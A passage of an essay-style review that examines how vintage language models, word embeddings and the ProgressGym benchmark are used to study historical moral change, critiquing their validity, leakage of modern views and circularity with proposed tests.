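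Other features of the trial make the cause of the change uncertain. Participants knew they were talking to a model of the past, and Talkie differs from GPT-5.5 in size, style and ability as well as in its cutoff. Talkie's web-trained twin would have been a closer comparison. The researchers took the second set of ratings within minutes of the conversation, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

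To test whether accuracy matters, researchers could add two groups. One would talk to a model deliberately made more bigoted than the historical record supports, and the other would read real letters and newspapers from the 1920s. If the distorted model changed beliefs as much as Talkie did, a teacher could not take a change in students' views as a sign that the students had learned something true.

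### Measuring moral language without a simulated speaker

Researchers can also measure the language of old texts directly, without asking a model to speak for anyone. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used embeddings of single words, which lie close together if the words appear in similar contexts. They used separate embeddings for each decade from 1800 to 1999, drawn mainly from Google's collection of digitised books. For a word with position $q$, the probability that it belongs to a class $c$, such as moral virtue or moral vice, is

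$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{-\lVert q-m_c\rVert}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\lVert q-m_k\rVert}}$$

where $m_c$ is the average position of a list of words already known to belong to that class. The closer "slavery" lies to the average vice word, the more negative its score.

The score for "slavery" started near the border between virtue and vice and became more negative, with a drop around the 1860s. The score for "democracy" became more positive. Both results fit what historians know, but they are easy to read too much into. A score near the border may only mean that both defenders and abolitionists were writing about slavery, not that half the country approved of it.

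The method also tracks a word, whose meaning may change over time. "Gay" appears morally irrelevant until late in the twentieth century because it had mostly meant cheerful. Reading that curve as a history of attitudes to homosexuality would wrongly suggest that few people objected to it in 1895, when an English court imprisoned Oscar Wilde for sex with men.

In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023) applied a similar method to 84 words, including "daughter", "foreigner", "pig" and "river". They measured how much closer each was to words of concern, such as "compassion", than to words of indifference, such as "apathy". The association with concern grew stronger between the 1830s and the 1990s. This may well reflect more sympathy, but "concern" can also mean worry, and writers can express concern about foreigners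 without showing them kindness.

The most elaborate of these methods is HistMoral, which Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues describe in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora* (2026). It starts from experiments in which living people see a word and name the first words that come to mind. If a cue such as "smoking" gets $T$ responses, of which $M$ are on a list of moral terms, its moral relevance is $M/T$. If $P$ of the moral responses are positive and $N$ negative, its moral polarity is

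$$\frac{P-N}{2T}+\frac{1}{2}$$

If 100 people respond to "smoking" and 20 of them give moral terms, 2 positive and 18 negative, the word's relevance is 0.20 and its polarity is 0.42, which is slightly negative because 0.5 is neutral. *Moral Association Graph* (Ramezani and Xu, 2025) had already found that such associations reflect people's moral beliefs today.

For past decades, HistMoral has to estimate these scores from text alone. For each decade, it links words that often occur next to each other and adds numbers representing the contexts in which each word appears. A neural network learns from American text from the 2000s and responses collected between 2011 and 2018 how this information relates to people's actual associations. HistMoral then applies the same network to text from earlier decades, back to the 1850s.

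On 937 present-day words left out of training, the estimated moral relevance had a correlation of 0.67 with people's responses. This is a good result for such a difficult task, but the estimates explain only about 45% of the variation among words, even in the period the network learned from. Applying the method to 1850 also requires assuming that printed text was related to people's associations in the same way as it is now.

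Ramezani and colleagues checked their historical estimates. Names of diseases scored as more morally relevant than random words, and political leaders' names scored higher than ordinary first names. Countries and peoples became more morally relevant in wartime, though only slightly on average. These results are reassuring, but a method could pass such checks and still be badly wrong about gambling in 1880. Researchers have no survey answers from 1880 to check a surprising curve against.

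Modern word meanings can also affect the measurement. HistMoral uses a modern list of moral terms and takes context from BERT, a language model trained on modern text, which may assign modern meanings to old sentences. *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon* (Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "discrimination" to show why this is a problem. In the 1800s the word usually meant telling things apart, and calling a Victorian "a man of discrimination" praised his taste. Only later did it come to mean unjust treatment.

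Researchers could check estimates for the early twentieth century more directly, against responses from people alive at the time. In 1910 Grace Kent and Aaron Rosanoff published the first word that came to mind when 1,000 people were given each of 100 words, including "thief", "justice", "priest", "whiskey" and "tobacco". Researchers could score those responses with the formulas above and compare the scores with HistMoral's estimates for the 1910s. They could also give a vintage model the same words, if the published tables were not in its training text. However, only a few of the 100 words have much to do with morals.

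### Supporters of women's suffrage who condescended to women

Speeches can show how people combined a moral position with their reasons for it, which scores for single words can't. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) searched the House of Commons debates in Hansard, the official record, for speeches about women's votes and political representation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 2,942 speeches as relevant and labeled whether each supported women's representation. It also checked them for hostile sexism, such as calling women irrational, and for benevolent sexism, which praises women in ways that restrict them.

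The model detected sexism in 54 percent of the opposing speeches and 21 percent of the supporting ones. In 1867 Sir George Bowyer supported votes for women but thought it would be "manifestly indecorous" for them to attend the hustings, the public election meetings, so he proposed that they use voting papers. Henry Labouchere, an opponent, called women "nervous, emotional" in 1905 and said they had little sense of proportion. Herbert Asquith, the future prime minister, said in 1899 that having women in the House would be intolerable, though he thought their influence in municipal work highly desirable.

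The true rates are probably higher, because two people who also read 300 of the speeches found sexism in 66, while Claude found it in only 39. Claude may also detect open hostility more easily than condescending praise, which would exaggerate the difference between opponents and supporters. The categories come from 1990s psychology. Researchers can reasonably use them to describe the speeches, but a simulated Bowyer should not recognize his courtesy as "benevolent sexism".

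The speeches are much better evidence of what members could say in Parliament than of what they believed, as Khursheed and colleagues recognise. A member who wanted to persuade reluctant colleagues had good reason to reassure them that women would remain modest. Counting speeches also gives more weight to members who spoke often. Between 1900 and 1918, 64 percent of the relevant speeches favoured women's suffrage, yet Parliament did not give any women the vote in parliamentary elections until 1918.

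### Using old texts to test a simulation

The Hansard study could test a simulation better than asking whether a simulated member of Parliament supports votes for women. A model that projects present-day attitudes onto the past would probably give its suffrage supporters the language of equal rights and leave out Bowyer's worries about decorum. A model that produces caricatures might make every opponent openly contemptuous and miss those who claimed to be protecting women from the roughness of politics. In both cases, the simulated members could vote correctly but give the wrong reasons for the period.

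For the test, a researcher would have the model write several hundred speeches for particular debates, with the real dates and a similar mix of speakers. The real and simulated speeches should be of similar length, because a longer speech has more chances to include a demeaning remark. The same classifier would then judge both sets with their source hidden. Its tendency to miss sexism would affect both, so the comparison should be more trustworthy than either percentage alone. People who know the period would still have to read a sample, since the classifier may detect sexism more reliably in a model's tidy prose than in a rambling speech of 1872.

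Word-based measures could test a simulation on many more subjects. A researcher could have a model write essays dated to each decade from 1850 to 1930, then calculate the moral scores of "gambling", "divorce" or "slavery" in both the essays and real texts from the same decades. If a word's score changed sharply in the real texts but stayed almost flat in the essays, the model would be making the past too uniform. Any lasting error in the measure would partly cancel out too, because it would affect both sets of texts.

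Agreement between a model's simulated moral views and period texts would be less informative if the model had been trained on the same texts. Talkie was trained on books and newspapers, so matching their moral language may show only that the training worked. On Poibeau's validity ladder, such a match supports a claim about texts. A harder test would use letters, diaries or court testimony outside the model's training data.

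## Uses in research on moral progress

Comparisons with old texts can show how moral views changed. Philosophers who study moral progress also ask whether the views improved and what changed them. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the 1750s. He was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to view it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously. A convincing simulation of Newton in 1754 might help explain what he couldn't see then and what would have changed his mind.

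### What would count as progress

Philosophers disagree about what improves when people turn against something like slavery. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell read Elizabeth Anderson's work on abolition as saying that people progress by acquiring moral beliefs that are true, or at least justified. But practice matters to Anderson too, since she argues that social movements change norms by establishing new ways of living that vindicate their claims. Michele Moody-Adams thinks progress is mainly a deeper grasp of concepts people already have, as when they realise that equality applies between men and women, not just among men. Peter Singer sees progress as a widening of the circle of beings whose interests count.

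Buchanan and Powell think each of these accounts leaves something out, and they list ten types of progress. They consider it an improvement that Europeans, who once condemned lending money at interest, now mostly accept it, though the change brought nobody new into the circle of concern. Widening the circle can also be a mistake, as when a society gives sacred objects moral standing and people suffer greatly as a result.

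They also distinguish progress from luck. Homicide in Europe has fallen about fiftyfold since 1450, perhaps at first because stronger states punished killers. This welcome change counts as moral progress in their "robust" sense only if people's moral capacities helped to bring it about or improved along with it. The distinction matters for simulations because a language model can at best show historians how people talked about killing, not how many murders took place.

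Many philosophers begin with changes that nearly everyone now approves of, such as abolition, and look for a theory that explains them. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) reports the objection that this takes present-day standards for granted. Philip Kitcher avoids starting from a list of modern values by judging moral norms on how well they perform the function of overcoming failures of altruism. A norm that lets neighbours settle a feud would count as progress in 1300 or today. But Kitcher's test still assumes that morality should be measured by this function, and a medieval bishop might well have said that morality's purpose was salvation.

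Buchanan and Powell more modestly advise judging particular changes rather than ranking whole eras. They also separate the claim that a change happened from the claim that it was an improvement. A simulation could support only the first.

### How ProgressGym works

The most ambitious attempt to use simulated people in this field comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on suitable values. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral errors by passing them back to users, a problem they call value lock-in. They propose a four-step method for AI systems to learn from history how moral views change.

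1. **Collecting text.** They gathered 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents, and sorted it by century.
2. **Building century models.** They took two sizes of Llama 3, a present-day model from Meta, and trained a copy of each further on each century's text. They then taught these 18 models to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had judged "timeless" and "value-neutral".
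3. **Measuring values.** Each model answers up to 5,104 questions, and the researchers summarise its answers in a list of 19 numbers, called a value vector. The numbers cover such things as deception, loyalty and views of the universe.
4. **Setting tasks.** The century models take the part of humanity, and a separate AI model has to learn from them, one century at a time.

In the PG-Follow task, the AI model sees which answers the current century's model prefers and has to adopt similar values. In PG-Predict, it sees the same information but scores higher if its values also resemble those of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI model also influences the simulated humans, who learn from its answers as well as from the next century's model. The score measures how closely the humans still follow the original historical path.

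Qiu and colleagues compared "lifelong" methods, which fit the AI model to each century's preferences as they arrive, with "extrapolative" methods, which project the trend in those preferences forward. If the century model's score for an answer goes from −1 (rejected) in one century to +1 (preferred) in the next, a straight-line projection gives +3 for the century after that. The AI model then trains on that answer as if the preference were three times as strong.

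Lifelong methods scored highest on PG-Follow (7.03 out of 8) and PG-Predict (31.7 out of 45). An extrapolative method that fitted a curve scored highest on PG-Coevolve, with 39.0 out of 45, but a lifelong method scored 38.6. Trying to predict moral change therefore brought little or no benefit over keeping up with it. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory. They give no score for an AI model that never changes its values, so it is hard to tell how much of each score comes from following moral change.

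### How the values are scored

All the scores depend on the value vectors. For model $s$, the number for moral dimension $d$ is

$$\phi_d(s) = \sum_x L_{x,d}\; m_s(a_0 \mid x)$$

where $L_{x,d}$ is 1 if question $x$ concerns that dimension and 0 otherwise, and $m_s(a_0 \mid x)$ is the model's average probability of choosing answer $a_0$ across several wordings. The researchers compare two models by cosine similarity, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction.

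Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral, but they define $a_0$ as the "progressively-inclined" choice. Which answer is labeled $a_0$ can change the score. Suppose one model's vector is (0.6, 0.4) and another's is (0.4, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.92. If the researchers had counted the opposite answer on the second dimension, the same model answers would give the vectors (0.6, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.4), and the similarity would be exactly 1.

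Some questions were also meant to be timeless but don't fit every era. One is about what a student at a local university should do after missing a graded assignment, but Oxford students in the thirteenth century had no graded coursework.

### Do the century models hold past values?

Qiu and colleagues checked the century models by comparing their value vectors. On worldview, models of distant centuries generally differed more than models of neighbouring ones, with some exceptions. On the moral foundations, such as harm and fairness, the models of all nine centuries had similar values. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But the same pattern would appear if the extra training had hardly changed Llama's values, and comparing the models with one another can't distinguish these explanations. They also acknowledge that the models seem to have limited ability to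 reflect historical trends in values.

There is good reason to suspect that Llama kept its own values. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about four characters per token, the text for all nine centuries comes to roughly 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth as much. Late training can have a large influence for its size, but the earliest centuries had especially little text. England had no printing press until 1476, so English text for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries has to come largely from modern editions and translations.

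One of the paper's own samples, *The Lady Poverty*, shows the problem. The database dates it to 1269 and labels its culture English, but it is an early twentieth-century English translation of a Latin allegory about Saint Francis of Assisi. A model trained on it learns how a modern translator thought a medieval friar should sound.

The cleaning added more modern language. Qiu and colleagues used Mistral-7B, another present-day model, to correct scanning errors and translate old English into modern English. A sample dated 1491 now begins, "When one of the lucky ones shall die". The text appears to be Caxton's treatise on dying well, which in modern spelling begins "When any of likelihood shall die", meaning when anyone is likely to die. Mistral seems to have mistranslated "likelihood" as "lucky", turning a practical instruction about the sick into a statement that the dying are fortunate.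 A researcher who found that idea in the answers of a model trained on fifteenth-century text might take it for late medieval piety.

The thirteenth-century model's answers also sound like a modern textbook. When asked about God and the King, it describes what other people believe, explaining that people in "many monarchies" often consider the king to be appointed by God. Bracton, an English legal treatise from the same century, states as fact that the king is under God and the law.

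Qiu and colleagues later trained a second set of century models, but again compared them only with each other and with an ordinary Llama model. Nobody seems to have tested either set against the moral views in texts the models had not seen. Qiu's later work has been more about the danger ProgressGym was meant to address. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how people and AI systems could reinforce each other's false beliefs, and finds some loss of conceptual diversity in real chatbot conversations around the release of new model versions. That partly supports the worry about lock-in, but it doesn't show that the century models reproduce the moral views of their periods.

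### Tracing moral change

The simplest use of simulated people is to ask the same question at several dates and plot the answers. This doesn't require each answer to be right. If $A_t$ is the real level of approval at date $t$ and $e_t$ is the model's error, the change that the researcher measures is

$$(A_2 + e_2) - (A_1 + e_1) = (A_2 - A_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

A model that makes every era seem ten points too tolerant would still correctly estimate the change in tolerance between two eras, because the errors cancel. But the errors are unlikely to be about the same when the amount and type of surviving text differ so much between the eras.

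ProgressGym illustrates this with a separate analysis that used no simulated speakers. GPT-4 rated a sample of the texts for qualities such as religion and liberalism, and a statistical model extended the ratings to the rest. The ratings for religion peaked in the sixteenth century and fell steeply after the seventeenth. Qiu and colleagues link the peak to the Reformation and the fall to the Enlightenment, science and revolution.

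The sources changed at the same time. The largest collection of early books, Early English Books Online, consists almost entirely of works printed before 1701 and is full of sermons. Legal documents, mostly American, make up about two-thirds of the whole corpus by length. Replacing sermons with court opinions would make the average text less religious even if nobody had lost their faith. The paper acknowledges that such changes in sources could bias the results. The statistical model's religion ratings were also unreliable for texts from the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, for which giving every text the same average rating would have been more accurate. A fairer comparison would follow one genre, such as funeral sermons, through all the centuries.

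How faithful the model has to be also depends on the theory of progress. To study the kind of change that interests Moody-Adams, a researcher needs to know when writers began applying "equality" to women, and a vintage model that represents public debate well might help. Finding out whether ordinary people's concern widened requires a model that represents the population, which no existing model can be said to do. For both purposes, text-based measures are often better because they use what people wrote. A simulation is most useful for questions that the writers never asked directly.

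### Withholding the abolitionists

Researchers could adapt the experiment proposed for New Woman novels to abolition by training a model without the abolitionists' writings. In Britain these included pamphlets, poems and sermons. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how they spread alongside petitions to Parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. Researchers could train two vintage models on text up to 1807, when Britain abolished its slave trade, and leave the pamphlets out of one. If that model were less likely to continue "The trade in slaves is" with a condemnation, the difference would be an estimate of the pamphlets' effect on the language of the time. A third model, trained with the pamphlets but without an equal amount of writing about canals, would show how much difference removing any text makes.

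Nobody appears to have done this, and suitable models don't yet exist. The vintage models that Luo and colleagues list have cutoffs from 1875 to 1930, so even the earliest was trained partly on writing from the decade after the United States abolished slavery.

Deciding what to withhold would be difficult, because newspapers reported the abolitionists' arguments, opponents quoted them and members of Parliament repeated them. If the researcher removes only the pamphlets, the model still learns the arguments elsewhere, and the effect looks too small. Removing everything that discusses the arguments would take out most of the public debate, which the experiment was supposed to explain. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with the historian Christopher Brown, describes opposition to slavery growing into a widespread movement over 150 years, so removing the pamphlets of the 1780s would still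 leave plenty of earlier antislavery text.

A smaller case would be more manageable. In July 1885 the journalist W. T. Stead published "The Maiden Tribute of Modern Babylon", a series of newspaper articles about the sale of girls for sex. The next month Parliament raised the age of consent from 13 to 16. The articles have a known date and text, and the training data for a model with a 1913 cutoff could include the whole controversy. A researcher could remove the articles and their reprints from that data, then remove the commentary in stages to see at which stage the effect disappears.

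Even a clear result would only show how texts influenced a model. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue that to show moral reasoning changed people's minds, the supposed cause must go together with the change, come before it and not share a common cause with it. The experiment meets these conditions for the models, because the researcher controls what goes into each one, but not for Britain. Some pamphleteers may have joined a movement that was already growing for other reasons, in which case changing opinion would have caused their pamphlets. In the *Asterisk* interview "Making Sense of Moral Change", Brown attributes the timing of British abolitionism to the American Revolution and its aftermath, which could have produced both the pamphlets and a public ready to agree with them.

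Rehren and Blunden also point out that a trend across a whole population can mislead. Suppose many Britons learned more about slave ships in the 1780s and many turned against the trade. The people who learned more may not have been the people who changed their minds. A historian could use local records to check whether towns that received the pamphlets early were quicker to petition than similar towns that did not. A model could suggest which arguments to look for in the petitions, but the evidence about people would come from the towns' records.

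### Could a vintage model make a moral discovery?

Besides the test with Newton's laws, Evans proposed measuring how surprising an idea is to a model just before someone first published it. A moral version of the Newton test would check whether a model trained on the writings of a slaveholding society could work out that slavery is wrong. No such experiment seems to have been published. The closest direct check, by Yakura and colleagues, recorded Talkie's verdicts but didn't test whether it could reach different ones by reasoning.

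For this use, the model needs the knowledge and concepts of its period, but it doesn't need to reflect how common each view was. Modern text leaking into the training data would ruin the experiment, since a single textbook could supply the conclusion. Dissenters from the period are almost as much of a problem, because a model that condemns slavery may simply be repeating one of them. According to the Open University, Jean Bodin called for the abolition of slavery in the 1570s and Antonio Vieira in the 1650s, well before John Woolman and his fellow Quakers developed an organised critique.

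Researchers can look for reasoning in a model by confronting it with an inconsistency. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe "consistency reasoning", in which people notice that they judge two cases differently, can find no relevant difference, and revise one judgement. Seventeenth-century Englishmen, for example, were outraged when North African corsairs enslaved English sailors. A researcher could ask a model of the period about the sailors, then about Africans on a Barbados plantation, and then whether the cases differ. But the Boston judge Samuel Sewall published much the same comparison in 1700, so a model trained on his pamphlet would already have the answer in its training data.

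A stricter experiment would remove all known dissenters from the training text and search what remains for the conclusion and its paraphrases. The researcher could also invent a practice that nobody had written about, such as a law allowing creditors to sell a debtor's grandchildren. If $c$ is the conclusion that the law is unjust, $r$ a set of relevant reasons and $r'$ a set of irrelevant ones of similar length, the quantity to measure is

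$$\log P(c \mid r) - \log P(c \mid r')$$

A positive value shows that the relevant reasons made the conclusion more likely. To rule out a general tendency to condemn, the researcher should also change a fact that ought to matter and check that the effect shrinks. For example, the grandchildren could be adults who had agreed to the debt.

Researchers might do better to choose a concept that people formed only after the cutoff. Activists in the United States began using the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s. A researcher could tell Talkie about a foreman who gives better shifts to women who go out with him. Talkie would probably condemn him for endangering the women's virtue, as reformers of the 1920s did. People later recognized that he denies them equal treatment at work, so a researcher should score the reason the model gives and not just its verdict. The case would also bear on Moody-Adams's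 claim, reported by Buchanan and Powell, that moral progress never produces new concepts and only deepens old ones. If a model trained on old text could build the idea from "equality" and "fair wages", that would suggest that the concepts needed to form it already existed.

Hindsight can make an accident look like a discovery. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the modern view in a single answer. Over a thousand answers, the chance of getting it at least once is

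$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The researcher would recognise that answer and publish it, while ignoring hundreds of other proposals, some of them terrible. To prevent this, the researcher should fix the questions and scoring in advance and report everything the model proposed. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because today's vintage models are weak at reasoning in general. Testing the model on non-moral puzzles of similar difficulty would show whether it could have succeeded.

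Even a convincing success would show only that people at the time could have reached an argument, and they may have changed their minds for other reasons. Rehren and Blunden examine experiments that Campbell and Kumar cite as evidence of consistency reasoning. In these experiments, the order of two dilemmas affects how people judge them. In one, the order moved the average rating by half a point on a seven-point scale, a much smaller change than a slave trader deciding to give up his ship.

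### Training AI systems to follow moral change

For ProgressGym's original purpose, the simulated past matters only as training material. An AI system meant to learn how moral views tend to change doesn't need to reproduce what a Norfolk farmer thought in 1350. But the simulated changes from century to century must be accurate, and nine centuries give only nine data points. Qiu and colleagues recognise that history offers just one trajectory and that trends can't predict wholly new moral concepts, which they suspect are a main source of progress.

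A more basic problem is that moral change is not always progress. Slavery had largely disappeared from England by 1200, yet by the late seventeenth century English colonists had written slave codes and English merchants were shipping Africans across the Atlantic in large numbers. A system that learned to follow English values from 1500 to 1700 would probably have become more accepting of slavery. PG-Predict would have given the system a higher score for predicting this change, because the scoring treats resemblance to later centuries as a measure of progress.

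Qiu and colleagues could reply that a system which ignores moral change is also dangerous, since one fixed on the values of 1700 would have gone on defending slavery. Qiu makes this case in an unfunded proposal, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*. The argument is a good reason to keep an AI system's values open to revision, but not to have the system extrapolate them, and ProgressGym's results offer little support for extrapolation.

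Real survey data would be a better test of these methods than simulations of past centuries. Gallup found that 42 percent of Americans supported the death penalty for murder in 1966. Support rose to 80 percent in 1994, then fell again. A researcher could give a method the answers up to 1966 and compare its prediction for 1994 with the actual result, without having to ask whether a model represents the people of either year. The surveys cover only a few decades, but they record changes in the direction of opinion, and the researcher could see exactly where the method went wrong.

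### The circularity objection

All four uses compare a simulated past with later views. If a model's picture of the past comes partly from present-day stereotypes, some of the measured change will reflect those stereotypes rather than real changes in moral views. The data could then repeat the error Butterfield criticized as Whig history, which presents the past as progress toward the present.

A simple formula shows how large the effect could be. Let $A_t$ be the share of people who really approved of something at date $t$, $B_t$ the share that present-day texts would lead a reader to expect, and $w$ the weight the model gives to the present-day picture. The simulated share is then

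$$S_t = (1-w)A_t + wB_t$$

Suppose that 60 percent of people approved of beating apprentices in both 1700 and 1800, but that modern writing suggests approval fell from 90 to 50 percent. If $w$ is 0.5, the model's estimates are 75 percent for 1700 and 55 percent for 1800, a 20-point fall that never happened. A researcher might then use this result as evidence of steady moral improvement, even though a belief in that improvement produced it.

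This objection applies particularly strongly to ProgressGym. Present-day models supplied its starting point, rewrote its sources and rated its texts, and its authors decided which answers leaned towards progress. Its trends may still be true, but their agreement with a textbook account of Western history is weak evidence for them.

The best reply is that $w$ depends on how the model is built, and researchers can test whether it is large. A vintage model with little leakage was trained on almost no text about later moral change, so its $w$ should be close to zero unless chat training reintroduced present-day views. For persona prompting and century models tuned from Llama, researchers need more evidence that $w$ is small.

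Cases in which moral change stalled or reversed are especially useful for testing whether models reproduce the past or a stereotype of steady progress. HistPhil notes that a conservative backlash against the French Revolution temporarily halted Britain's antislavery movement. Faithful models of the 1780s, 1790s and 1800s should reproduce this interruption, whereas stereotyped ones would probably show a steady rise in antislavery sentiment. Obscure reversals make better tests, because a present-day model's training text may describe this famous one. Between 1907 and 1917, for example, six American states abolished the death penalty entirely, and by 1920 five of them had restored it. A researcher could have Talkie write newspaper editorials dated 1905, 1915 and 1920, and compare them with real editorials from those states that were not in its training text.

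English law on interest also changed direction. Parliament permitted interest of up to 10 percent in 1545, banned it in 1552 and tolerated it again in 1571. ProgressGym has only one model for the sixteenth century, so it could not show the reversal. Tests of this kind need models or dates only a few years apart.

As a placebo test, researchers could also shuffle the documents so that each "century" contained a random mixture of dates, then train the models as usual. Because the sets would no longer differ by period, the value vectors should show no trend. If the model labelled "thirteenth century" still came out more pious and less liberal than the one labelled "twentieth century", the trend would have to come from the labels or from what the base model already associated with them. If the trend disappeared, researchers could rule out that source of circularity, though a change over time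 in the mix of sermons and court opinions could still explain the original result.

These tests can't answer the objection about standards that Sauer and colleagues report. Even if a model reproduced every reversal in the debate over capital punishment, people would still disagree about which ones were improvements. Sauer and colleagues also raise the possibility that if earlier generations were confident but badly wrong about morality, we could be too. Researchers should therefore record how views changed before anyone labels a change as progress, and publish the record without the labels. Someone with a different standard could then reach a different verdict from the same evidence without retraining the models.
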